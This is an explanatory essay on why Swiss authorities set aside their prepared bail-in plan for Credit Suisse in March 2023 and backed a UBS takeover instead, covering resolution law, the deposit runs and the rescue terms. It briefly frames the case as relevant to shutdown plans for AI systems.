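# Credit Suisse 2023: why the prepared resolution plan was not used, and what that suggests about shutdown plans for AI systems

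## How a failing global bank is meant to be resolved

Resolution is the legal process by which an authority restructures or winds down a failing bank while keeping its vital services running. Governments wrote the present rules after the 2008 financial crisis, mainly for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which are on an international list of banks whose failure could damage the world financial system. Credit Suisse was one of two Swiss banks on that list. In March 2023 it became the first G-SIB to face imminent resolution, according to *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), a report the Expert Group on Banking Stability wrote for the Swiss finance ministry. The Swiss authorities had a resolution ready to carry out, but they instead used emergency law to support a takeover by UBS, the other Swiss bank on the list. Those who have studied the case still disagree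 about why. Their disagreement also bears on prepared procedures for suspending or withdrawing an AI system on which many others depend, since these have much less history behind them than bank resolution.

### From bankruptcy and bail-outs to bail-in

A company that cannot pay its debts normally goes bankrupt. A liquidator collects and sells its assets, then pays its creditors in order of rank. *Resolution-Bericht 2020* (2020), by the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), describes how this works for a bank. FINMA withdraws the bank's licence and appoints a liquidator, who immediately pays out protected deposits of up to CHF 100,000 per customer from the bank's remaining liquid assets. If those fall short, a deposit insurance scheme covers the shortfall, up to a ceiling that was then CHF 6 billion. All other creditors wait until the courts have settled every dispute over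 the bank's assets and debts and the liquidator has sold the last asset.

That may be tolerable for a small bank, but the economy cannot replace a very large bank's deposits, loans and payment services at short notice. Swiss law uses this test to decide whether a bank is systemically important. Many standard banking contracts also let the other side terminate as soon as an authority intervenes, so opening proceedings can itself drive away the business from which creditors hope to recover their money. A global bank is also a group of companies under many different laws. FINMA expected that if each country's authority opened its own proceedings over the local part, the result would be complex and hard to manage.

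In 2008 governments mostly used public money to keep failing financial groups out of bankruptcy. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany rescued large groups, and Switzerland rescued UBS. Bail-outs put the cost on taxpayers and lead investors to expect that the state will rescue any sufficiently large bank. In November 2011 the G20 endorsed an alternative, the *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions*. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, wrote this standard. The FSB's decisions are not binding, so each country had to put the Key Attributes into its own law. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) summarises them as covering the powers that a resolution authority should have, the plans that large banks and their authorities must prepare, and regular assessments of whether those plans are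 feasible. Shareholders and unsecured creditors, rather than taxpayers, are to bear the losses, in the same order as in a liquidation.

The main instrument for this is the bail-in, in which the authority rebuilds the failing bank's capital by writing down shareholders and creditors, or by converting creditors' claims into shares. According to the FSB's *Principles on Bail-in Execution* (2018), the Key Attributes require that the authority be able to write down shares and unsecured claims as far as needed to absorb the losses, and to convert such claims into shares. The authority must also be able to write down or convert debt whose contract already provides for conversion or write-off, if the contractual trigger has not yet been met.

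### The layers that absorb losses

A bail-in only works if the bank has enough debt that an authority can convert without harming depositors or trading partners. The rules therefore require a G-SIB to hold several layers of funding meant to absorb losses. Regulators usually express each layer as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a safe government bond counts for little and a risky loan for much more.

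The first layer is common equity tier 1 (CET1), which consists of paid-in share capital and reserves. The second is additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, debt without a maturity date that counts as capital. Under the Swiss contracts that FINMA described, an AT1 bond is written off or converted into shares when CET1 falls below 7% of risk-weighted assets. Such contracts can also contain other triggers, and the later dispute over Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds concerned one of them. The third layer is bail-in bonds, which the group's holding company issues. They look like ordinary debt, but FINMA can convert them into shares in a resolution. Capital and bail-in debt together make up the bank's total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC). At the end of 2019, the Swiss requirement for the Credit Suisse group was 10% CET1, 4.3% AT1 and 14.3% bail-in instruments, before any rebates.

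FINMA requires bail-in bonds to fall under Swiss law and Swiss courts, so that a foreign judge has less opportunity to block a conversion. Every buyer must accept in the contract that FINMA may convert the bonds. Banks may not sell them in small denominations, which keeps most retail savers from buying them. Systemically important Swiss banks may not hold each other's bail-in bonds at their own risk, because one bank's resolution would then impose losses on the others.

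FINMA could lower a large bank's requirement for bail-in debt if the bank made itself easier to resolve, so a better-prepared bank could have less of this debt to absorb losses. FINMA's *Resolution report 2023* (2023) records that by the end of 2022 Credit Suisse and UBS had both received the maximum rebate, which was 62.5% of a possible 5.7 percentage points of risk-weighted assets, or about 3.6 points.

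### A single-point-of-entry bail-in, step by step

FINMA's preferred strategy for both large banks was a single-point-of-entry bail-in, in which the home authority alone carries out the resolution at the group's top holding company. For Credit Suisse, that company was Credit Suisse Group AG. The operating banks in Zurich, London and New York would stay open and outside the proceedings. Losses in those subsidiaries still reach the holding company's investors, because the holding company lends the subsidiaries the money it raises from bail-in bonds. When a subsidiary loses too much, the holding company cancels the loan, which restores the subsidiary's capital.

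Resolution starts when FINMA finds that the bank is in danger of insolvency. Under Swiss law, any one of three grounds is enough: a well-founded concern that the bank owes more than it owns, serious liquidity problems, or a breach of the capital requirements. FINMA is supposed to act before creditors suffer avoidable harm. It may order a restructuring only if there is a reasonable prospect that the restructuring will succeed, or at least that some of the bank's services will continue.

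With help from the bank and outside experts, FINMA then estimates what the new shares would be worth to the creditors who receive them and compares this with what those creditors would get in an immediate bankruptcy. It cannot approve the plan if any of them would do worse than in bankruptcy. FINMA acknowledged that both figures are estimates made in a hurry with the information at hand. The FSB's version of the safeguard gives creditors a right to compensation afterwards if they receive less than they would have in a liquidation.

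Ideally FINMA approves the plan on a Friday evening, after the stock exchange has closed. The approval takes legal effect at once, and creditors of a systemically important bank have no vote. Shareholders and creditors can appeal to the Federal Administrative Court, but the appeal does not suspend the plan, and the court can only award compensation, not unwind a bail-in. FINMA can also suspend counterparties' right to terminate their contracts for up to two working days, and they lose that right altogether if the bank meets its licence conditions again by then.

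FINMA then imposes losses in a fixed order. It writes the share capital down to zero, so the old shareholders lose their ownership, and then writes off the AT1 bonds. Next, according to FINMA's 2023 *Focus on the large global Swiss banks*, it converts the holding company's bail-in bonds into shares, which makes the bondholders the bank's new owners. Swiss law would in principle allow a bail-in to extend to other unsecured claims and finally to deposits above CHF 100,000, but smaller deposits and secured claims are exempt. Under the single-point-of-entry strategy, the conversion stops at the holding company's bonds and does not affect the creditors of the operating banks.

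Before trading begins on Monday, the bank announces what has happened, and its branches open as usual. The Swiss exchange suspends trading in the old shares and the converted bonds. FINMA expected trading in the new shares to start three days after the bail-in at the earliest, and later on foreign exchanges. The FSB (2021) described practical difficulties for banks with securities in several markets, such as halting trading everywhere and getting new shares to investors abroad. FINMA can limit the new owners' voting rights for the first months and checks whether anyone who ends up with a large stake is suitable.

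A bail-in can therefore recapitalise the bank over a weekend, but restructuring the business afterwards takes much longer and involves new management, selling some units and closing others in an orderly way. If the bail-in fails or is impossible, FINMA's fallback is to break up the group, resolve its companies one by one and keep only the essential functions running.

### An invented balance sheet

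Suppose a bank has assets of CHF 500 billion, risk-weighted assets of CHF 250 billion, and layers of capital that roughly follow the percentages above. It then loses CHF 40 billion on bad loans.

| CHF billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 500 | 460 | 460 |
| Deposits and other operating debts | 430 | 430 | 430 |
| Bail-in bonds | 35 | 35 | 0 |
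| AT1 bonds | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Shareholders' equity (CET1) | 25 | −15 | 30 |
| CET1 as a share of risk-weighted assets | 10% | below zero | 12% |

The shareholders lose their 25 billion and the AT1 holders their 10 billion, which covers 35 billion of the 40 billion loss. The holders of the bail-in bonds bear the remaining 5 billion, because they give up claims of 35 billion and receive shares with a book value of 30 billion. The market may well price those shares lower. Depositors lose nothing. In a bankruptcy, the bondholders would probably have done worse. If a forced sale of the assets had brought in 420 billion, the depositors and other creditors of the operating banks, who are owed 430 billion, would have taken all of it.

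A loss of 20 billion gives an odder result. The old shares would still have a book value of 5 billion, but a bail-in would wipe them out because FINMA must write the share capital down to zero before it converts anyone's claim into shares. The bondholders would then exchange claims of 35 billion for shares with a book value of 50 billion. The less a bank has lost, the more wealth a full bail-in moves from one group of investors to another, at least on paper.

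### Solvency and liquidity

A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, and liquid if it can pay what is due today. A solvent bank can be illiquid because banks lend for years and borrow money that customers can withdraw at once.

The same invented bank could run out of cash before any loan goes bad. Of its 500 billion in assets, 100 billion is cash or securities it can sell immediately, and the rest is mortgages and business loans. A rumour spreads, and customers ask to withdraw 120 billion within a week. The bank still has all its 25 billion of equity, but it cannot pay the last 20 billion. It could try to sell loans quickly, but if buyers offer only 20 billion for loans with a book value of 30 billion, the bank loses 10 billion, its CET1 drops to about 6% of risk-weighted assets, and its liquidity problem starts to become a solvency problem.

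A bail-in at this point would raise CET1 from 25 to 70 billion, or 28% of risk-weighted assets, but it would bring in no cash, because conversion changes who has a claim on the bank without changing its assets. The extra capital might persuade customers to stay, and it would make a central bank more willing to lend. But if customers keep leaving, somebody has to lend the bank the money to pay them. FINMA can stop a run by temporarily forbidding a bank to make payments, but this also stops the payment services that resolution is meant to protect.

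The 2008 rescue of UBS, which the Expert Group on Banking Stability called "a classic solvency crisis", had shaped Swiss thinking. Credit Suisse, by contrast, remained well capitalised to the end and suffered a run. FINMA had warned in 2020 that, under the liquidity rules then in force, systemically important banks had no more liquidity than other banks, that the rules would probably not cover the needs of a resolution, and that Switzerland had no explicit state backstop for the purpose. Stricter liquidity rules took effect in July 2022, but banks had until January 2024 to comply. The Federal Council, the Swiss government, was still only planning a public liquidity backstop, meaning state-guaranteed central bank loans to a systemically important bank.

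### The plans and the authorities behind them

Swiss law requires several plans for each large bank, and discussions of Credit Suisse often confuse them. The bank writes the recovery plan, which FINMA approves. It describes how the bank would save itself without the state, for instance by raising capital, selling a division or shrinking businesses that tie up cash. FINMA writes the resolution plan, which covers the entire group worldwide, including the single-point-of-entry bail-in and the restructuring afterwards. The bank also writes the Swiss emergency plan, which covers only the functions that the Swiss economy needs, mainly domestic deposits, loans and payments. Credit Suisse had moved most of these functions into a subsidiary, Credit Suisse (Schweiz) AG. The emergency plan is used only under the fallback strategy, once a bail-in has failed or proved impossible.

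Switzerland divides the work among three authorities. FINMA supervises the banks and is the resolution authority. The Swiss National Bank (SNB) decides which banks are systemically important and acts as lender of last resort. The Federal Department of Finance (FDF), the finance ministry, prepares the Federal Council's decisions on public money and guarantees.

### What FINMA had said about Credit Suisse

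FINMA published an assessment of Credit Suisse's planning every year from 2020. In each of the three assessments before the crisis, it judged the emergency plan effective and the preparations for resolving the whole group unfinished. In February 2020, FINMA (2020) called the emergency plans of both large banks effective, with a reservation for UBS and none for Credit Suisse. In the accompanying report, it rated the preparations for global resolvability as not yet sufficient, because they had not advanced far enough for the global resolution plan to be credible. It added that no plan could guarantee success, since the outcome would depend on a crisis that is hard to foresee.

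The gap narrowed over the next two years but did not close. FINMA's *Resolution report 2021* (2021) said the large banks had become better able to recapitalise the group and supply figures in a crisis, but still had work to do on financial ties within the group and on restructuring after a bail-in. FINMA (2021) also noted that the authorities still had to finish their own requirements, particularly on liquidity.

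In its last assessment before the crisis, in March 2022, FINMA (2022) called the planning "well on track" but with gaps. It again approved Credit Suisse's recovery plan and again found the Swiss emergency plan effective. The 2022 edition of FINMA's *Focus on the large global Swiss banks* reported a successful test of the banks' ability to deliver the data for a bail-in, and said that work on valuations and restructuring would last at least until the end of 2022. FINMA's *Resolution report 2022* (2022) gave 2024 as the latest date for completing the whole programme. By early 2023, FINMA had publicly judged the Swiss emergency plan ready but had not yet said the same of the global plan.

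FINMA did not publish its assessment for the end of 2022 until April 2023, after the takeover, and the assessment did not take that spring's events into account. Al Arabiya reported in *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn Swiss watchdog says* (2023) that Credit Suisse scored green for its recovery plan, its emergency plan and its resolvability. By then the bank had carried out dry runs and tested again whether it could produce the data for a bail-in within 12 hours. For the recovery plan, however, green meant only that the document as a whole met the legal requirements. FINMA had not confirmed that Credit Suisse could carry out the plan, and during 2022 it had sent the bank several written reminders to review its crisis preparations.

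## The run on Credit Suisse and the decision of 19 March 2023

Credit Suisse came through the 2008 crisis in better condition than UBS, but it never shrank its investment bank as far as it had planned. It also went through a series of scandals, including its loans to Mozambique, its spying on its own employees, and its heavy losses in 2021 on Archegos, an investment firm it had financed. According to *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the report of the Swiss parliament's Parliamentary Investigation Committee, the bank paid over CHF 11 billion in fines, settlements and damages between 2012 and 2022, and its annual results for those years add up to a loss of CHF 32.3 billion.

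### The first run, October 2022

On 1 October 2022 an Australian journalist tweeted about trouble at an unnamed large international investment bank. Many readers assumed the bank was Credit Suisse, which had reported a loss of CHF 1.9 billion for the first half of the year and had changed its chief executive in July. Its share price fell 11% the following Monday. In the first half of October, clients and trading partners withdrew up to CHF 12–15 billion a day, according to the FSB.

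The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's liquid assets with the net outflow it should expect over thirty days of stress, and regulators normally require at least 100%. In September 2022, Credit Suisse had a ratio of 180% and liquid assets of CHF 230 billion, which implies an expected outflow of roughly CHF 128 billion. According to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), clients then withdrew CHF 138 billion of deposits in the last quarter of the year, much of it in October. That was more than a third of the CHF 370 billion they had held at the end of September.

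Credit Suisse met these withdrawals without borrowing from the central bank, and the group as a whole stayed above the required ratio. But in November the bank disclosed that certain subsidiaries had drawn on their liquidity buffers and that it had fallen below some of the requirements for individual companies within the group.

The bank could have asked for emergency liquidity assistance (ELA), a central bank loan to a solvent bank against collateral. The parliamentary committee found that the bank decided not to ask three times between October and December, partly because it would have had to disclose the loan and feared how that would look. At the end of October it also withdrew an application for a separate SNB facility of up to CHF 10 billion. It had not prepared enough collateral to borrow a much larger sum later, and the SNB had no power to make it prepare more.

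### Preparing a resolution

FINMA began preparing for a failure before the October run. In April 2022 it asked Credit Suisse to work out how it would strengthen its capital in an emergency, and in mid-July it told the bank that its answers were inadequate. In a crisis, the three Swiss authorities coordinate through a Committee on Financial Crises, which does the operational planning, and a Steering Committee, which makes the strategic decisions. The Committee on Financial Crises held a special meeting on Credit Suisse on 3 August. The Steering Committee heard about the problem almost three weeks later, when the situation was still considered under control. On 5 October the authorities switched to crisis mode, and by the middle of the month FINMA was drafting a restructuring order and a restructuring plan.

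A Swiss order would have had effects in several countries, so FINMA worked with the bank's Crisis Management Group. International standards require such a group for every G-SIB, made up of the home authority and the main host authorities. For Credit Suisse, the host authorities included the Bank of England, the US Federal Reserve and the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and New York's financial regulator joined in November. The SEC had to be involved because converting bonds into shares was likely to fall under US securities law, and the New York regulator oversaw the bank's branch there.

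FINMA had already planned a valuation exercise, and after new rating downgrades in early November it decided to run it on live figures. Credit Suisse had to estimate what it would be worth in a resolution and how a specific restructuring plan would change its balance sheet and income. About 70 people from the authorities in the Crisis Management Group worked on the results over the weekend of 5 November. FINMA carried out a second valuation in March 2023. During this work, it cut the time it needed to launch a resolution to five days, from between seven and ten.

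Preparing the documents took as much coordination as preparing the figures. English law governed some of the debt that FINMA intended to convert, and foreign authorities had to be ready to recognise a Swiss decision. FINMA therefore gave those authorities English translations of its German drafts while still working on the drafts. On the morning of Saturday, 18 March 2023, it sent the group near-final documents. By Sunday the restructuring ruling, the plan and the appointment of an agent to carry it out were ready for signature. FINMA's chair had also asked Sergio Ermotti, a former chief executive of UBS, whether he would run the restructured bank.

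The government's preparations were less advanced, as Switzerland still had no public liquidity backstop. On 1 November 2022 the authorities concluded that the government might have to create one by emergency decree, and the Federal Council arranged a special meeting for 4 November. Ueli Maurer, then finance minister, had the meeting cancelled, explaining that the Steering Committee had decided against requesting a backstop, partly because Credit Suisse feared the public reaction. The outflows had slowed by then, and on 7 November the committee confirmed that it would not request a backstop for now.

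Maurer briefed his colleagues orally because he was afraid of leaks. When Karin Keller-Sutter succeeded him at the turn of the year, he described the bank to her as stable, although its liquidity had worsened again over Christmas. From January the authorities compared the economic costs of the options, but the Federal Council did not discuss the comparison until the acute crisis in March. The parliamentary committee criticised this because ministers could have had weeks to think about a choice they eventually faced over a weekend.

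### Looking for a buyer

The authorities were looking into a sale at the same time. In October 2022 the chairman of the SNB's governing board, Thomas Jordan, sounded out the chairman of UBS on the sidelines of a conference in Washington, and on 21 October officials first discussed a takeover by UBS. Jordan and Maurer also held informal talks with the chairman of Credit Suisse, which participants called "non-meetings". FINMA attended only three of them, because it objected that they produced no binding demands.

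On 29 December it made such demands itself, telling Credit Suisse to list possible buyers, set up an online data room where a bidder could inspect its books, and plan for a rapid takeover by UBS. The bank named four possible buyers in early January and had the data room ready by mid-month. Its plans covered both a slower sale with competing bidders and an emergency sale, for which UBS was the only realistic Swiss buyer. By the time UBS made its hurried bid, the authorities had had a UBS takeover in mind for five months.

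January and February were calmer. Credit Suisse sold close to CHF 4 billion of long-term bonds and rebuilt part of its liquidity. On 9 February it reported a loss of CHF 7.3 billion for 2022.

### The second run, March 2023

On 10 March, Californian regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, and investors began to worry about other banks. Credit Suisse had no links to the American banks that failed, but on 9 March it had postponed its annual report because the SEC had questions about its financial controls. When it published the report on 14 March, it acknowledged material weaknesses in those controls. The next day the chairman of Saudi National Bank, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, ruled out putting in more money. Credit Suisse shares fell by 30% that day.

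Deposit outflows rose from CHF 1.6 billion on Monday and 2.7 billion on Tuesday to 13.2 billion on Wednesday, 15 March. On Wednesday evening FINMA and the SNB announced that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements and that the SNB would lend to it if necessary. Credit Suisse applied for ELA the same night. On Thursday it received CHF 48 billion from the SNB, and clients withdrew another CHF 17.1 billion. On Friday they withdrew 10.1 billion more, bringing the five-day total to CHF 44.7 billion.

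As depositors withdrew money, trading partners asked for more collateral or stopped dealing with the bank, and Euroclear, which settles securities trades, stopped using it for payments in Swiss francs. The run also spread to Credit Suisse (Schweiz) AG, the subsidiary that held the functions the Swiss emergency plan was supposed to protect. On Friday morning the bank asked to borrow another CHF 20 billion. FINMA judged that without this loan the bank would have been insolvent by midday.

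The SNB could make the loan because the Federal Council had issued an emergency ordinance on Thursday evening. The ordinance created two new kinds of credit. One, ELA+, required no collateral, but the SNB would be repaid ahead of other creditors in a bankruptcy. The other was the public liquidity backstop that the government had put off in November. The government did not publish the ordinance until Sunday. That morning, Credit Suisse estimated that it needed about CHF 100 billion for the first three days of the new week, to cover withdrawals, advance payments to other banks and the cash that foreign regulators would expect it to hold.

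### The three options

The FSB and the Expert Group on Banking Stability describe a choice between a merger with UBS, the prepared resolution and nationalisation. FINMA lists a fourth option, bankruptcy of the group, in which the Swiss emergency plan would keep essential functions running. FINMA had drafted a bankruptcy ruling in case a restructuring no longer seemed likely to succeed.

In a merger, UBS would take over the whole group under a private contract. Credit Suisse's shareholders would receive something for their shares, and the holders of its bail-in bonds would become creditors of UBS without losing anything. In resolution, FINMA would have carried out the single-point-of-entry bail-in, and the shareholders would have lost everything. FINMA estimated that this would have increased the bank's capital by around CHF 73 billion. FINMA would also have replaced the chair of the board,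 suspended shareholders' rights for a time and ordered a change of strategy. Under nationalisation, the Federal Council would have used emergency law to make the Swiss state the sole owner, responsible for running the bank and for all its risks.

Each option, including the bail-in, needed large SNB loans with a state guarantee behind part of them, and therefore emergency law.

The authorities set nationalisation aside early but never ruled it out completely. The FSB reports that they expected the other two options to stabilise the bank better and cost taxpayers less, and FINMA also mentions legal and regulatory difficulties. In January 2023 a working group began to plan temporary state ownership of the Swiss business in case the group went bankrupt. The Federal Council discussed nationalisation again on 17 March and rejected it only for the time being. The parliamentary committee's view is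 that by 19 March the authorities had developed nationalisation as fully as the other two options.

Swiss law also let FINMA transfer a failing bank's business to a buyer as part of a resolution. FINMA did not pursue this, because lawmakers had designed the power mainly for smaller banks and nobody had used such a power on a G-SIB.

### From Wednesday to Sunday

The Steering Committee met at noon on Wednesday and decided to keep all options open but to have a solution by Sunday evening, before Asian markets opened. At four o'clock UBS's chairman handed officials a single page of conditions. The authorities had the most trouble with three: SNB loans without collateral, a state guarantee against losses, and lasting relief from capital and liquidity rules. The eventual deal included the first two.

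Talks between the banks made little progress, and officials largely took over the negotiations. On Friday, they told Credit Suisse that FINMA saw only two ways forward, a takeover by UBS or liquidation. The parliamentary committee's English text uses "liquidation" loosely, calling the resolution plans "liquidation plans", so the warning may well have meant a bail-in. On Saturday, Credit Suisse proposed the American asset manager BlackRock as a buyer, but BlackRock's management declined.

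By Saturday evening the authorities had reached an agreement with UBS without Credit Suisse's direct participation. Credit Suisse's chairman learned only then that UBS was offering CHF 1 billion. Overnight Credit Suisse wrote to the finance ministry that it found the price unacceptable, along with a clause that would have let UBS withdraw if Credit Suisse's condition deteriorated badly. On Sunday morning officials warned the chairman that without a deal the bank would reach the point of non-viability, but they suggested that the price could improve. The Federal Council offered to increase its guarantees if UBS paid more, and it seriously considered forcing the merger through. In the afternoon the banks agreed on CHF 3 billion, so the state took on additional risk partly to get Credit Suisse's shareholders a higher price.

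The Finance Delegation, a small parliamentary committee that can approve urgent spending on parliament's behalf, accepted CHF 109 billion in federal guarantees shortly before six. The government and the banks announced the takeover at half past seven. The authorities preferred the takeover mainly because they expected it to restore confidence faster and with less risk than the first bail-in of a G-SIB.

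FINMA told the FSB that it would have ordered the resolution that Sunday if the negotiations had failed. In its view, the bank had reached the point of non-viability because it was running out of cash, even though its capital still met the requirements. The documents, the briefed foreign authorities and the approach to Ermotti make FINMA's claim believable. However, the Parliamentary Investigation Committee held 79 hearings and still could not establish what would have happened. It considered a restructuring, temporary state ownership, a forced sale to UBS and bankruptcy all possible, and concluded that the authorities had apparently not agreed on a second choice. FINMA's statement is good evidence of what FINMA was prepared to do, but weaker evidence of what the Swiss state would have done, because the necessary guarantees depended on the Federal Council and the Finance Delegation, and the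 Federal Council was also weighing a forced merger that Sunday.

### The terms

The table sets out the terms of the takeover and the public support around it.

| Term | Maximum, CHF billion | Used, CHF billion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for Credit Suisse's shareholders | 3 | 3 | Paid in UBS shares |
| Federal loss guarantee | 9 | 0 | For losses on a set of Credit Suisse assets, after UBS had borne the first 5 billion |
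| ELA | 50, together with the next facility | 38 | Existing SNB instrument, against collateral |
| Liquidity-shortage financing facility | Included in the 50 | 10 | Existing SNB instrument |
| ELA+ | 100 | 50 | No collateral, but priority for the SNB in a bankruptcy |
| Public liquidity backstop | 100 | 70 | Federal guarantee, and priority for the SNB in a bankruptcy |
| Shareholder votes | – | – | Emergency ordinance suspended the vote at both banks |

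For comparison, Credit Suisse's market value at the end of 2022 was CHF 11 billion, a quarter of its book value. The loss guarantee covered hard-to-value assets that did not fit UBS's business, about 3% of the merged bank's total assets. FINMA also ordered Credit Suisse to write off about CHF 16 billion of AT1 bonds.

The FSB notes that no resolution authority has the power to override the shareholders of a bank that is buying another. Suspending the UBS shareholder vote therefore required an emergency decree, and would have required one even if UBS had bought Credit Suisse's shares in a resolution. UBS's board still had to agree. The Swiss competition authority first heard of the plan on 17 March and could not examine it in time, so it let FINMA decide on the merger.

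### How much liquidity support there was

Official accounts give several different totals for the public support, and most of the differences come from what each of them counts.

The largest figure for liquidity alone is CHF 250 billion, which both FINMA and the Expert Group use. It is the sum of the limits, which were 50 billion from the two existing SNB facilities, 100 billion of ELA+ and 100 billion under the backstop. But Credit Suisse had borrowed only CHF 168 billion by the end of March: 38 billion of ELA, 10 billion from the liquidity-shortage facility, 50 billion of ELA+ and 70 billion under the backstop. It drew 20 billion of the ELA+ on 17 March, then the other 30 billion and the 70 billion under the backstop on 20 March.

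The parliamentary committee says that CHF 257 billion of public funds was made available. It does not show how it calculated this total, but the figure matches the sum of the CHF 48 billion lent through the existing facilities, the full limits of the two new ones, and the CHF 9 billion loss guarantee. The guarantee was a promise to cover losses, so it does not belong in a total for liquidity. Elsewhere the committee mentions CHF 88 billion of emergency assistance, which is the ELA and ELA+ that Credit Suisse drew.

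The Federal Department of Finance (2024) excludes the CHF 50 billion of ordinary SNB assistance from the package of 19 March because the SNB could lend that money under its existing rules. That leaves CHF 200 billion of liquidity under emergency law. The federal government guaranteed only half of this, and the loss guarantee brought its total exposure to the CHF 109 billion that the Finance Delegation approved. The CHF 168 billion that Credit Suisse borrowed is the best guide to the size of its cash shortage, although it includes money drawn as a precaution.

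### Closing and repayment

Outflows fell sharply after the announcement, although the merger did not take legal effect until 12 June 2023. Foreign authorities first had to approve it, and UBS had to register its new shares with the SEC because some of Credit Suisse's shareholders were American. The public loans supported the bank in the meantime.

By then Credit Suisse had repaid the 70 billion it had borrowed under the public backstop, the last of it by the end of May. The federal government and UBS signed the detailed loss guarantee on 9 June, three days before the closing. UBS then reviewed the assets, marked some of them down in its own accounts and decided it no longer needed the guarantee. On 11 August it ended the guarantee and the backstop. According to finews.asia's *UBS Terminates Federal Guarantees for CS Takeover*, Credit Suisse had repaid the last of the 50 billion of ELA+ by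 10 August.

UBS announced the repayment of only those SNB loans that were based on emergency law, which did not include ordinary emergency liquidity assistance (ELA). Le News' *Fury as UBS ends government guarantee for Credit Suisse* (2023) overstated this by reporting that the banks had repaid all SNB loans. In December 2023, FINMA still listed CHF 38 billion of ELA as outstanding.

The state lost nothing on its guarantees. According to the Federal Department of Finance's *Credit Suisse/UBS* (2023), the federal government earned about CHF 200 million from them. A fact sheet from the same department breaks this down into CHF 100.7 million for keeping the backstop available, CHF 60.6 million for the risk on the amounts drawn, and CHF 40 million for setting up the loss guarantee. The SNB received a further CHF 537 million, of which CHF 476 million was the risk premium on ELA+. The total is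 about CHF 738 million, close to the roughly CHF 730 million Swissinfo reported.

The support carried some risk despite these receipts. The Expert Group considered the SNB's loans fairly safe, because they were short-term and UBS became liable for them after the merger. But it thought there was a "non-negligible likelihood" of a real loss on the CHF 9 billion guarantee, a risk that taxpayers carried for almost five months. The fee UBS paid for the guarantee was less than half a percent of the amount covered.

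## Three explanations of why the plan was not used

The Swiss authorities say they did not use the prepared resolution plan because the merger with UBS was a better option. If so, the plan would still be useful when no such option is available. Others hold that the plan was workable, but that the authorities decided against it because they were cautious and their preparations had gaps. In that case, more preparation should help. A more pessimistic view is that no government will bail in a global bank, however good the plan. If that is right, more preparation will change little.

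### A better option was available

FINMA told the FSB that resolution should always be a last resort, used only if no other measure would stabilise the bank equally well. *Deep Dive Parent Bank Resolution Planning* (2025), a paper by the Zurich law firm Homburger, describes global resolvability as the Swiss system's first line of defence and the Swiss emergency plan as the fallback. These descriptions are compatible because the paper ranks the plans for a bank that has already failed, while FINMA was comparing resolution with a sale that would avoid it. On FINMA's principle, neither plan is needed if a buyer appears in time, so the fact that they were not used does not indicate a defect in them.

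The case for the merger rested largely on what clients would be told on Monday morning. A merger would mean that their bank was about to become part of UBS, a stronger bank, whereas a bail-in would leave them at Credit Suisse, with new managers, former bondholders as owners and years of restructuring ahead. Urban Angehrn, then FINMA's chief executive, conceded in April 2023 that a resolution would have provided a capital buffer and secured the bank's liquidity. But he thought it would have further damaged the bank's reputation, and he doubted that confidence would have returned quickly in such a difficult market. According to the FSB, the authorities expected a merger to give clients, creditors and markets immediate certainty.

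On this argument, the crisis was a loss of confidence in a bank that had enough capital. The parliamentary inquiry later found a capital problem as well, according to the Federal Department of Finance's *Was haben Sie aus der CS-Krise gelernt, Frau Bundesrätin?* (2024), a notice of a radio interview with the finance minister. If so, a bail-in would have addressed more of Credit Suisse's problems than the authorities acknowledged at the time.

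The authorities' other main concern was the state of the markets. Thomas Jordan, who chaired the SNB's governing board, told the press conference on 19 March that markets were very fragile and that a resolution would have been "anything but helpful". Four days later the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* quoted him as saying that a resolution could have triggered a global financial crisis. The Expert Group on Banking Stability cites both statements.

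The Federal Council explained its decision to parliament at the end of March. Daniel Tarullo, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, quotes the SNB's summary of that explanation in an opinion he wrote for the Swiss government (Tarullo 2023, in *Swiss Too-Big-To-Fail Approach and the Feasibility of Resolution*). Clients had lost so much trust in Credit Suisse that a resolution might not have restored it. A bail-in would also probably have caused massive turmoil in the markets that month, which could have made the resolution fail and spread the trouble to other banks. A panic elsewhere would in turn have given Credit Suisse's clients another reason to leave.

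Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, made the same comparison more broadly, saying that every other option was riskier for the state, the taxpayer, the financial centre and international markets (Swissinfo, *UBS-Credit Suisse merger was ‘best solution’ says Finance Minister*). In a later interview, which Swissinfo also reported, she said, "We couldn't play Russian roulette with our economy." A year after the takeover, she told a press conference that the authorities had averted an uncontrolled collapse because UBS was willing to take over Credit Suisse (Keller-Sutter, 2024, *Speaking Notes*).

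Some of the most alarming official statements do not bear on the choice between a merger and a bail-in. Dawn (2023) quotes Keller-Sutter as saying that, without the authorities' intervention, Credit Suisse would have gone bankrupt on Monday morning and the Swiss economy would probably have collapsed. The Federal Department of Finance warned in a set of questions and answers that the uncontrolled failure of a global bank could set off a global financial crisis. These are good reasons for intervening that weekend, but the resolution FINMA had prepared was also meant to prevent an uncontrolled failure. The authorities' case against the bail-in therefore depends on the narrower claims that Jordan, Angehrn and the Federal Council made about trust and market turmoil.

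The FSB gave the authorities' account its most important outside support. In its October 2023 review, it concluded that the events showed the international framework was sound, because the framework had given the Swiss "an executable alternative" to the solution they preferred. The FSB found that no material obstacle to a resolution had remained, and the foreign authorities involved confirmed that they had been ready to support one.

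A fallback plan can be useful even if nobody carries it out, because it lets an authority refuse a bad offer and gives the other side a reason to settle. On the Friday, officials had told Credit Suisse that FINMA would move to liquidation without a deal, so the prepared resolution plan may have helped bring about the deal that replaced it.

However, "executable" means only that FINMA could have ordered the resolution on Sunday and that other countries would have recognised it. Clients might still have left on Monday, and the FSB acknowledged that the effect of a bail-in on the markets is hard to assess after the fact. The FSB was also judging its own standard, in consultation with the authorities that had handled the failures, and none of them had much reason to find that the standard had failed. The FSB's review lists a good deal of remaining work, including work to reduce the uncertainty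 of choosing resolution. Reducing that uncertainty would be less necessary if the authorities had passed over the plan only because they had a better offer.

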